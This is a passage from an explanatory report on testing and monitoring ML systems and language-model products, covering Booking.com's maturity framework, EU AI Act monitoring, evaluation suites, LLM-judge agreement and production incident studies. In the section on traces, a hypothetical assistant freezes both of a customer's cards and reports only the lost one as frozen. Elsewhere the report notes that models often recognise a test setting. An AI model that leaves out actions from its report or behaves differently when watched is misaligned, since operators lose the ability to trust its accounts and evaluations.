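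This order is questionable, because an organisation automates releases one level before it has to collect detailed measurements from live models. A company at level 3 could release a new fraud model every Sunday with excellent version control but no monitoring of the model's inputs. Its ML test score would be low, because the final score is the lowest of the section scores. Microsoft claims that incidents are more likely to lead to improvements at higher levels, but gives no evidence.

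Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services that automate these steps, so their advice also promotes their products. Google Cloud's levels apply mainly to predictive models, and Microsoft has a separate maturity model for generative AI. *Advance your maturity level for Generative Artificial Intelligence Operations (GenAIOps)* assigns an organisation a level based on its score on a questionnaire.

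### Booking.com's 25 attributes

Booking.com runs hundreds of ML systems, for tasks such as personalisation, translation and fraud detection. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* argues that a single maturity level for an organisation is of little practical use, because its systems differ in maturity. The company therefore assesses each system on 25 attributes. Most attributes have a minimal and a full requirement, and the rest have only a full one.

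| Attribute | Minimal requirement | Full requirement | First required at level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Beats a simple baseline | Also has validated input data | 1 |
| Responsiveness | None | Meets speed and throughput targets | 1 |
| Availability | None | Meets its service agreement | 1 |
| Operability | Runs on a service | Staff can disable, update and revert it | 1 |
| Understandability | Partial documentation | Complete documentation | 1 |
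| Fairness | None | A check found no undesired bias | 1 |
| Ownership | None | A team has the job of maintaining it | 1 |
| Standards compliance | None | Meets rules such as those on personal data | 1 |
| Vulnerability | None | Input data exclude bots | 1 |
| Maintainability | Code under version control | Also fully readable | 2 |
| Modularity | Partly modular code | Fully modular code | 2 |
| Testability | Tests cover 20% of the code | Tests cover 80% | 2 |
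| Effectiveness | An A/B experiment shows a benefit | A repeat six months later confirms it | 3 |
| Usability | None | Runs in a serving system | 3 |
| Resilience | Up to 30% of pipelines fail in a quarter | At most 10% fail | 3 |
| Adaptability | Partly adaptable | Adaptable, for example by frequent retraining | 3 |
| Repeatability | Partly automatic pipeline | Fully automatic pipeline | 3 |
| Monitoring | Covers model performance | Also covers feature drift and other metrics | 3 |
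| Discoverability | None | Appears in a registry | 3 |
| Readability | Meaningful variable names | Modular code in one style | 3 |
| Traceability | Logs some metadata | Logs all metadata and outputs | 3 |
| Efficiency | Automatic basic operations | Optimised use of computing resources | 4 |
| Explainability | None | Predictions are explainable | 4 |
| Cost effectiveness | None | Revenue exceeds running costs | 5 |
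| Scalability | None | Resources grow with traffic | 5 |

The gap for an attribute is 0 if the system meets the full requirement, 1 if it meets only the minimal one and 2 if it meets neither. For N attributes, the quality score is

Q = 100 × (1 − sum of gaps / 2N).

With 25 attributes, the gaps can sum to at most 50, so each point of gap lowers the quality score by two points. A system must meet the requirements of one maturity level before it can reach the next, and some requirements rise from minimal to full at higher levels.

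The system in the earlier sample assessment has no unit tests, and its training is entirely manual. These two large gaps are worth 4 points in total. Four small gaps add another 4 points: staff can't revert the system to an earlier version, it adapts only partly to change, its monitoring is incomplete, and its last A/B experiment is more than six months old. The total is 8, so Q = 100 × (1 − 8/50) = 84. The system stays at level 1 because level 2 requires tests for at least 20% of the code.

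If the team fixed everything except the missing tests, the quality score would rise to 96, but the level would still be 1. A system that met only the requirements for level 1 would score about 30. The two numbers are most useful together because the score shows how much work remains and the level shows which work to do first.

The order of that work is debatable. Writing tests for a fifth of the code would bring the sample system to level 2, but its staff would still be unable to restore an earlier version after a bad release. That ability is not required until level 3, though for a system in heavy use it is probably more urgent than the tests.

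Booking.com expects more of systems that matter more to the business. An experimental system needs to reach level 1, an ordinary production system level 3 and a critical one level 5. A production system is critical if it meets any of four conditions: it gets more requests than 66% of production systems, more than four teams or products depend on it, it generates over 1% of the company's yearly revenue, or it is strategically important. The first condition alone always makes about a third of production systems critical. None of the conditions directly concerns harm to customers, so a model that rarely runs but can lock people out of their accounts might need only level 3, unless the company considered it strategically important.

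### Automatic assessment and its limits

The rollout at Booking.com took two years. The company built a registry that records each system's training pipeline, code, test results and documentation. Once a month, a program reads the registry, identifies gaps and produces a report on each system. Only the readability and modularity of the code still need human assessment. Heads of department see how their systems compare with the company average, which serves as an informal ranking.

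Automatic checks prevent teams from scoring themselves generously, but they can cover only what the registry records. For example, the company assigned every system to a team, and when a team dissolved, its systems passed automatically to another. Some teams didn't know they had inherited a system, and others lacked the skills to maintain it or had no plans to do so. Some owners were senior managers with no technical knowledge of the system. An automatic check for an owner's name would pass all of these systems. The company had to ask its product directors to reassign the work.

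Teams also complained that some requirements were arbitrary and too strict, including those on test coverage, how often to retrain, and repeated comparison with a baseline. Booking.com replied that it had based its thresholds on industry standards or on the distribution across its own systems. The distribution is a weak defence, because it shows what is usual at the company instead of what is necessary. For instance, if systems fail when they train more slowly than 80% of the others, a fifth will always fail, even if all of them are fast. The published thresholds are also inconsistent, since the sample assessment requires tests on 50% of the code and the framework requires 80%.

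Still, the company changed the framework in response. It dropped less necessary requirements from each level and adapted others to particular kinds of model. For example, image and language models need people to label new data, so the company set different requirements for their retraining and baseline comparisons.

A failure at Booking.com shows how several gaps can combine. When the company began selling flights, it reused a model that recommended departure airports. One team owned the page showing the recommendations, another had developed the model, and a third maintained its data. When one of the data sources failed, the model began to recommend the most popular airport in the dataset. A review found gaps in ownership, monitoring, testability, adaptability and robustness, and the company believes that closing them could have revealed the problem sooner. That seems right, since the share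 of visitors who got the same airport would have jumped immediately, and a monitor could have tracked it. But the review came after the failure, so the case doesn't show that an earlier review using the framework would have singled out this model.

### Cheap baselines and the reported improvement

In the most informative part of the rollout, Booking.com experimented on production systems with no retraining schedule. It compared these systems with simple, cheap baselines in non-inferiority tests, which check whether the alternative is worse by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose a card company loses $1.10 a card to fraud with its model and $1.12 with a simple rule, and can tolerate losing an extra 5 cents. The simple rule passes if the experiment rules out an increase of more than 5 cents.

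In most cases, the baseline passed. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* concludes that the production systems had got worse, since they had beaten a baseline when they were new. That is probably true of many of them, but a fraud model that had only ever saved 3 cents a card would also fail to beat the rule by the 5-cent margin, without having got worse. Either way, the company was maintaining complicated models for little benefit. It now requires each system to beat a simple baseline in a regular experiment.

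It ran similar experiments on old systems without a clear owner, and as a result removed dozens that people had believed to be valuable. Some of these experiments improved business results, which suggests the old models had been doing harm. The experiments are stronger evidence than any checklist score because they measured the effect on the business directly.

The evidence that the framework itself improved quality is weaker. After the rollout, more systems met the requirements for almost every attribute, with large gains in accuracy, testability and documentation. But there was no control group, and the company trained its staff and introduced new tools for testing, version control and monitoring during the same period. The chart of individual systems over time shows a selected subset, and the teams in that part of the rollout had volunteered. Quality scores were also higher in teams with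 several ML specialists, who might have run better systems under any framework.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because a team that closes a gap raises its quality score by definition, whether or not the system fails less often. Monitoring was one of the largest gaps, and the company expected a new central platform to close it for every system without any effort from the teams. That would raise their scores even if nobody responded to the alerts.

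### Monitoring as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these practices compulsory for high-risk systems, which include those that affect employment, education and access to credit. The Act requires the provider (the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name) to have a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures that specify, among other things, which tests the provider will run before, during and after development, and how often.

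Article 72 also requires the provider to monitor the system after launch. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and include its monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks and the technology. The article specifies no metric, threshold or frequency, so the provider still has to make most of the decisions that Breck and colleagues leave to a team.

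Another organisation may hold some of the necessary data. If a software company sells a loan-scoring model to a bank, only the bank knows which customers repaid. These rules probably would not apply to the card company's own fraud model, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its credit-scoring category. That could change if the loans department used the fraud scores to set credit limits.

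The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that providers need in order to show compliance were late. The new regulation also lets small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way.

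Manufacturers of medical devices already have to monitor their products, and the Act lets them add the AI requirements to their existing plans. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises European guidance from December 2025 on this monitoring. The guidance describes a fuller procedure than Article 72 does, though it isn't specific to AI. Manufacturers choose their data sources and methods in advance, collect data actively instead of waiting for complaints, and use the results to revise their risk assessment and the device's design.

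The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for AI systems' monitoring plans. An earlier version of the law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required a binding template by February 2026. Guidance leaves providers more freedom, but the Commission may publish it only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. If a provider waited for the guidance before it began monitoring, and its labels took eight weeks to arrive, it would have about five weeks of labelled predictions by the time the rules applied.

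## Testing and monitoring products built on language models

Suppose the card company adds a support assistant to its app. A customer asks about a $4 charge in Lisbon, a search program finds the relevant help pages, and a language model reads them and writes an answer. The model can also call tools, programs that look up a payment or freeze a card. Another company, the provider, trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The card company's engineers write the prompt (the text the model receives with each question), choose the help pages and build the tools.

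The provider can change the model. Many providers let customers request a fixed version, but they eventually withdraw it. Hosted models also change through updates that providers don't always announce, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes note in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). The switch to cents was a similar problem, but the fraud team could look at the payments table then, whereas it has no copy of the hosted model to inspect.

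### Which of the 28 tests still apply

Of the 28 tests in the ML test score, eleven carry over almost unchanged to products built on language models, thirteen need a new form, and a product team cannot run the other four. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, is therefore only partly right that the score focuses on traditional systems and not on the problems of generative AI.

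| Test | Status | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data 4. Project rules | Carries over | Block prompts that contain full card numbers |
| Data 6. Speed of new features | Carries over | Time the launch of a new tool |
| Data 7. Feature code | Carries over | Unit-test the code that builds prompts |
| Model 1. Review | Carries over | Review prompts and tool descriptions like code |
| Model 5. Simpler model | Carries over | Compare with a cheaper model or plain search |
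| Model 6. Slices | Carries over | Score each language and topic separately |
| Model 7. Inclusion | Carries over | Compare answers across dialects and groups |
| Infra 6. Canary | Carries over | Give a new prompt or model 1% of conversations |
| Infra 7. Rollback | Carries over | Restore the last prompt and model version |
| Monitor 1. Dependency notices | Carries over | Read the provider's announcements |
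| Monitor 6. Speed | Carries over | Track response time and cost per conversation |
| Data 1. Schema | New form | Define valid tool calls and answer formats |
| Data 2. Useful features | New form | Remove one part of the prompt and retest |
| Data 3. Feature cost | New form | Weigh each part's benefit against its length |
| Data 5. Privacy | New form | Check what the logs and the provider keep |
| Model 2. Offline and live metrics | New form | Compare test scores with solved problems |
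| Model 4. Effect of staleness | New form | Measure the harm from old help pages |
| Infra 3. Whole pipeline | New form | Run from question to answer, tools included |
| Infra 4. Check before serving | New form | Run an evaluation suite |
| Infra 5. Tracing one example | New form | Record every step of a conversation |
| Monitor 2. Inputs match schema | New form | Reject invalid tool calls as they happen |
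| Monitor 3. Skew | New form | Check that tests and live server build the same prompt |
| Monitor 4. Age | New form | Alert on old pages and on withdrawal dates |
| Monitor 7. Live quality | New form | Grade a sample of conversations |
| Model 3. Hyperparameters | Out of reach | Only the provider can tune the training |
| Infra 1. Reproducible training | Out of reach | Only the provider can retrain |
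| Infra 2. Model code | Out of reach | Only the provider has the code |
| Monitor 5. Numerical stability | Out of reach | Only the provider sees the calculations |

Some of these choices are debatable, and a team that runs an openly available model on its own servers can do more. But two of the four unreachable tests are in the infrastructure section, so a team without access to the model can earn at most 5 points there. The ML test score is the lowest section score, so that team's product cannot reach the top band, which requires more than 5 points.

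Schema checks change the most for products built on language models. Customers can type anything, so their input has no range to check, but the model's tool calls do have a structure. For example, the schema for a refund could require a positive amount no larger than the original payment, and a program can reject any call that breaks this rule before any money is sent.

Rollback can fail because the provider may no longer offer the old model, even though the team can always restore the old prompt.

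### Running an evaluation suite on every change

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring each one. In one task, a test customer with two cards might ask the assistant to freeze the one she lost. A program then checks that the lost card no longer works and the other still does. A question about fees is harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so the team lists the facts a good answer must contain. A person or another model then compares the answer with the list.

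The team runs the suite whenever somebody edits the prompt, changes a tool or switches to another model. It should also run the suite every night, since the provider may change the model even when nobody at the card company has changed anything.

Maiorano describes a suite of this kind for an assistant that answered questions about marketing data and was still in internal use. Every change to the main code triggered a run, and there were 38 runs in four weeks. The suite grew from 59 cases to as many as 133 as staff found new ways for the assistant to fail. To pass, a build had to meet five targets:

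- at least 80% of tasks succeed
- at least 90% of follow-up research questions keep the earlier context
- at least 95% of safety cases pass
- at least 80% of answers that need a source cite one
- 95% of responses arrive within 15 seconds

Engineers reviewed any build that narrowly missed a target, and the program rejected any build with a measure below 70% of its target. It rejected two builds, the first two it tested, because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Both had 100% task success, so a check of task success alone would have passed them.

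This is a good argument for setting several separate targets, but weak evidence that the suite protects customers. The two builds count as severe failures on the same measure that rejected them, and no outside customers used the product. The task-success target was also loose. The assistant had succeeded on about 92 to 95% of tasks before the study, so a change could have lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points without triggering a review.

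Task success gradually fell from 100% as the test suite got harder. A team that adds test cases should therefore run the old and new versions of its product on the same cases instead of comparing this week's score with last month's.

A higher score on the test suite is useful only if it means better results for customers. Teams can check this with the old method of deliberately serving a worse model, which is easy here because providers sell cheaper ones. If the cheaper model scores six points lower but just as many customers solve their problem without phoning, the suite is measuring something that customers don't need. Recent models also often identify a situation as a possible test, so a good score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in live use.

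### Traces and separate checks on retrieval

A trace is a record of everything an agent, such as this assistant, did in one conversation: each prompt, the pages it received, each tool call with its result, and how long each step took. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to freeze a lost card. The assistant freezes both of the customer's cards, unfreezes the other one, and replies that the lost card is frozen. The reply is true, but the other card stopped working for a minute, and this is recorded only in the trace.

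Naveed and colleagues list other faults that a final answer can hide, including loops, needless tool calls and tasks left half done. In four of the cases in Maiorano's data that the release program rejected, the request had gone to the wrong part of the system or the program couldn't extract a needed measure. A language model that graded only the text of the answers accepted all four. Judging a system only by its answers is fair for a question about marketing data, but not for an agent that can freeze cards.

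Traces also let a team check retrieval, the search for relevant pages, separately from the answer. Suppose the fraud team's colleagues in support write 200 questions and note which help page answers each one. The search finds the right page for 170, and the assistant answers 163 of those correctly. It also answers 12 of the other 30 correctly, from general knowledge or luck. That makes 175 correct answers out of 200, or 87.5%. Of the 25 failures, 18 followed a failed search, so improving the search program would probably help more than improving the language model.

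The answer itself needs two checks, one for whether the retrieved pages support it and one for whether it is true. Suppose the company cuts its foreign fee from 3% to 2.5%, but the search program still holds the old version of the fee page. Retrieval finds the right page and the answer matches it, but the customer is told the fee is 3%. Only an alert on the age of the stored pages, or a check against the current fee, would catch this error.

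### How well LLM judges agree with people

If an assistant handles 50,000 conversations a week, staff can't read them all. Many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs against written criteria, on a sample of live conversations. The judge makes mistakes, so the team needs to know how closely the judge's grades match human grades.

Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

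κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Maiorano's study, two people graded the same 60 answers and agreed on 83%. Chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, so kappa was only 0.36. The LLM judge agreed with one person on 80% of answers (κ = 0.44) and with the other on 73% (κ = 0.15). These figures are rough because there were only 60 answers, but in this sample the people were hardly more consistent with each other than with the judge.

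The largest comparison, by Norman and colleagues, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On a well-known set of chatbot answers, they report that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because with three equally common verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie), chance agreement is one third and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure leaves out. On questions with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for the worst judge to 0.88 for the best, so a team has to test the judge it plans to use.

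Some claims that language-model judges match people rest on an unfair comparison. Researchers often pool several people's grades into one label, which removes some individual mistakes. They then compare the judge with that label but compare the people only with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) made matched comparisons of people and judges on three sets of tasks, including summaries of computer code, and people did better overall on all three.

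Agreement among LLM judges is not evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). However, the humans agreed so little on how comprehensive an answer was that no judge could have matched their average closely.

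Language-model judges give much better results when asked narrow questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than the best single judge, at 0.75. Kappa varied by criterion, from 0.34 for whether a reply embellished the user's beliefs to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges notes on each step an agent had to complete and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which inflates these figures. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, recommends that each set of criteria cover only one quality, because combined criteria produce inconsistent scores.

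The support team should therefore ask "Does the answer state the current fee?" instead of "Is this a good answer?" It should also trust average grades more than single ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human and judge ratings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.60 on individual outputs, but much more strongly when the ratings were averaged for each model. Averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that affects every grade.

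### Known biases of LLM judges

The best-known bias is position bias, in which a model judging two answers may favour whichever comes first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that this bias has nearly disappeared from strong recent models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two older judges.

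Other biases remain. When one of two factual answers was padded or given an emotional tone, the 2026 judges' average accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%. The judges were also less likely to choose the better answer when it included a citation. Penalizing the citations may have been reasonable, since they were invented, and some of the emotional rewrites may have been less clear. But if a support team makes its assistant sound warmer, the assistant's score could fall even though its answers are just as accurate.

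Studies disagree on how answer length affects the verdicts of language-model judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, Lukassen and colleagues found that recent judges rate padded answers lower, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers. The studies used different tests, and a correlation measured on ordinary answers can miss how a judge reacts to pure filler. Some judges also favour their own outputs, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found in models that judge images and text. A team should therefore avoid grading an assistant with the model that runs it.

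A language model judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be biased. One small model in Norman and colleagues' study almost always repeated its verdicts, yet it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating each judgment at least three times, using two different kinds of test set, and checking for position bias before trusting a highly repeatable judge.

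The support team should also have two people grade a few hundred of its own conversations, save those conversations, and have the judge regrade them every week. The judge is usually a hosted model too. If its grades on these conversations change, the provider has changed the judge, and a fall in the assistant's score may not mean that the assistant has got worse.

Feedback from customers is an independent check. Few customers click a rating button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. It is more useful to track whether a customer asks for a person, rephrases the question or phones within a day. However, a customer who believes a wrong answer does none of these things, and discovers the mistake only on the next statement.

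### How many graded outputs a team needs

Suppose the old version succeeds in a share p₁ of conversations and the new one in a share p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level, a team needs roughly this many graded outputs per version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800, graded conversations for each version. If the support team grades 500 conversations a week on each version, it will need nearly eight weeks.

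Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 90% to 45% on 1% of requests, such as those in Portuguese. The overall average falls by only 0.45 points, and detecting that takes about 71,000 graded outputs per version. If all the graded outputs are in Portuguese, about 20 per version are enough. A team that doesn't know where the fault is could test 100 slices of its requests separately, but at the 5% significance level it should expect about five false alarms.

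Maiorano's largest suite had 133 cases. If a team tested the old and new versions on separate samples of that size, it could reliably detect a fall in the pass rate from 90% only if the rate dropped to about 77.5% or lower. The team can detect smaller falls by running both versions on the same cases and counting the results that changed. If a new version breaks 3% of cases and repairs 1%, about 780 cases are enough to detect the two-point fall. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some results will change by chance and the team will need more cases than that.

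Mistakes by the judge further increase the number of outputs needed. If the judge passes 95% of good answers but also 20% of bad ones, a real fall from 90% to 88% good answers shows up as a fall in the pass rate from 87.5% to 86%. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 8,000 outputs instead of 3,800.

The judging is cheap. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgments by the 2026 judges cost $0.31 to $7.28, so 7,600 would cost about $2 to $55, though long conversations would cost more. Generating the answers takes longer. Maiorano's suite needed about six more seconds for each added case. At that rate, 3,800 cases would take over six hours unless the team ran many at once.

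### Readiness rubrics for prompts and agents

Varanovich's version of the ML test score for agents is one of several readiness rubrics from 2026. Guinard's *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) rates prompts on nine readiness levels modelled on NASA's and adds a score with minimum thresholds.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on each of four dimensions: its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and its governance. A requirement with no evidence does not count as met. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), also by Maiorano, instead takes a weighted average of measures such as task success, support from sources, cost and response time, and leaves out any that are missing. If the support assistant scores 0.9 for success and 0.6 for support from sources, with equal weights, its average is 0.75. If the team stops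 measuring support from sources, the average rises to 0.9. A manager who sees only that number would think the product had improved, although the harness lists the missing measures next to the score and blocks a release that breaches policy, whatever its average.

Rubrics for a single industry can be more specific. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) has reviewers grade a banking product's outputs from 0 (unusable) to 5 (ready for production). Among other things, they check whether the model completed every required step, since a test that compares only final answers would miss a skipped one. They also check whether the model added unsupported claims and whether a person could retrace how the model reached its result.

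## Failures in deployed systems and whether the tests would have caught them

Readiness rubrics, whether for fraud models or for agents, assume that a team that works through the list will avoid the failures that matter. That is true only if five premises hold:

1. The failures that matter are of kinds that engineers know about in advance.
2. The list has an item for each kind.
3. The check fires early and reliably enough to prevent most of the harm.
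4. Teams carry out the check in substance and not just on paper.
5. Somebody acts on the result.

If each of the five premises held for 90% of serious failures, independently of the others, a checklist would prevent only about 59% of them. The last two premises depend on how people behave, but we can test the first three against records of real failures.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest ML pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. They classified the outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from distributing the work across many computers. Most outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with distributing the work.

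The exact figures come from two accounts by other people, and in both, about a third of the outages were ML failures. Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to ML. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, says that 30% were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". Huyen's figures leave 37.5% for ML rather than 30%, possibly because some failures involved ML without being inherent to it.

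The usual causes of failures are familiar to any software engineer. McGlohon lists improperly validated releases, overloaded servers, and unexpected interactions between systems. Huyen's examples include a scheduler error and a program that incorrectly joins data from several sources.

The count is weaker evidence against ML checklists than it first appears, because "not specific to ML" describes where a failure started, and a test can still catch the failure by its effects. The bad join in the last example gives the model wrong features, which several of the 28 tests could detect, including the unit tests for feature code and the comparison of inputs with a schema. The switch from dollars to cents might also count as an ordinary software fault.

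The count also includes only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. People are more likely to notice and report a scheduler that stops the whole pipeline than a model that slowly gets worse, so the true share of ML failures is probably higher than a third. Huyen argues that ML failures can also be more dangerous, because they are harder to detect and fix, and expects their share to grow as the tools for running ML systems mature. The count also comes from a single pipeline that ran on many computers. A company that serves one model from one machine would have fewer coordination failures.

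### Incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and sells access to them. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used incidents recorded in the company's database from June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands linked to generative AI, and the same number from other cloud services for comparison. To study causes, they read a much smaller set by hand, choosing severe incidents with a detailed explanation and leaving out false alarms. They could not publish the exact numbers because of company policy.

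| Root cause | Share of severe incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty graphics processors produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload program accepts a malformed dataset |
| Customer's use of the service | 14.1% | Badly formed queries overload a processor |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

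Infrastructure caused the most severe incidents, but only by a small margin. The symptoms were less evenly split. About half the incidents (49.8%) made the service slow or unreliable, and 35.7% were failed deployments. The other 14.5% were silent failures, in which the service returned a bad result without an error. Most of these were poor answers, and the rest were content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

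People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% in other services. In generative-AI services, 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, so a person's report was better evidence of a fault than an automatic alert.

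Chen and colleagues partly blame how new the services were. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from those for other kinds of cloud service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 in other services. The data end in early 2024, so the monitoring may well have improved since.

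### What the counts mean for the ML test score

The ML test score does not meet the second premise if that premise means that the list covers every kind of serious failure. Breck and colleagues deliberately left out general software practice, so none of the 28 tests is aimed at a problem such as an expired password. According to the Google figures, most outages are of roughly this kind. A manager who takes the score as a measure of readiness for production, as its subtitle suggests, could therefore overlook the most common causes of outages.

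This gap is smaller than it sounds, because engineers already have good tools for failures that stop or slow a service. A company needs both an ordinary software checklist and the ML test score, and some of the 28 tests help with both kinds of failure. For example, Microsoft's engineers ended 15.2% of the severe incidents by rolling back a change, twice the share they ended by fixing code.

The faulty graphics processors are a harder case because someone listing ML faults would be unlikely to think of worn-out hardware, and a monitor on response times would show nothing unusual. But a check on the quality of live answers could detect the gibberish even if nobody had predicted its cause. Checks on outputs rely much less on the first premise than checks for a particular fault do, but they show engineers only that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the same symptom could come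 from hardware, configuration, code or misuse, which makes the cause slow to find.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude language models on several kinds of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first bug began on August 5. Claude Sonnet 4 normally ran on servers set up for prompts of ordinary length, but 0.8% of its requests went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages go there too, so some people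 had a much worse experience than average. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix took longer to reach some platforms.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips introduced the second bug, which occasionally made the model give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English received an answer with Thai characters in the middle, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

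The third bug had a longer history. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, discarding the unlikely ones and choosing at random among the rest. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they ranked different tokens as most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

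But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain models and batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Turning on debugging tools could change the behaviour, which made the bug very hard to study. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12.

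Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed reports from the community with helping to isolate the bugs. It listed two issues there as resolved on September 9, then added three days later that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Underwood had warned in *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021), a talk about an invented outage, that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often the first to detect a problem.

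Anthropic already followed much of the 28-test checklist. It ran evaluation suites before a release, had engineers try out the models, and gave new versions to a small canary group first. These checks were too weak to catch the faults. When the routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, it could lower the overall success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request failed. Most of those requests probably did not fail, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

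Comparing quality across groups of servers would have been more likely to find the routing bug. The ML test score includes a test of quality on slices, but its examples are users' countries and film genres, and the relevant slice here was a type of machine. The score also includes a check on live quality, which can detect a routing error only if it goes through the normal routing. Anthropic regularly ran evaluations, but concluded afterwards that it should run them continuously on its production systems.

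The closest advice for the third bug is a detail in the test on model code, where Breck and colleagues suggest asserting that individual steps of an algorithm are correct. A test could have compared the approximate method's most probable tokens with the exact ones, but it would have had to run on a TPU with one of the affected batch sizes, because the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

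Privacy rules slowed the investigation as well, since Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations. Underwood's talk gives an example of the same conflict, in which two engineers at an online yarn shop pull 100,000 customer searches from the logs to find out why recommendations look strange. The searches help them solve the problem, but using them risks customers' privacy. Underwood recommends giving engineers no access by default, logging any emergency access and reviewing it afterwards, and anonymising data where possible. A team that has set this up in advance can investigate quickly without giving everyone access.

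### Claude Code in March and April 2026

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic developed evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones. Seven months later, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, were again complaining about worse results, and at first Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem. This time the faults were in the software that assembles the model's prompts and manages each session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes.

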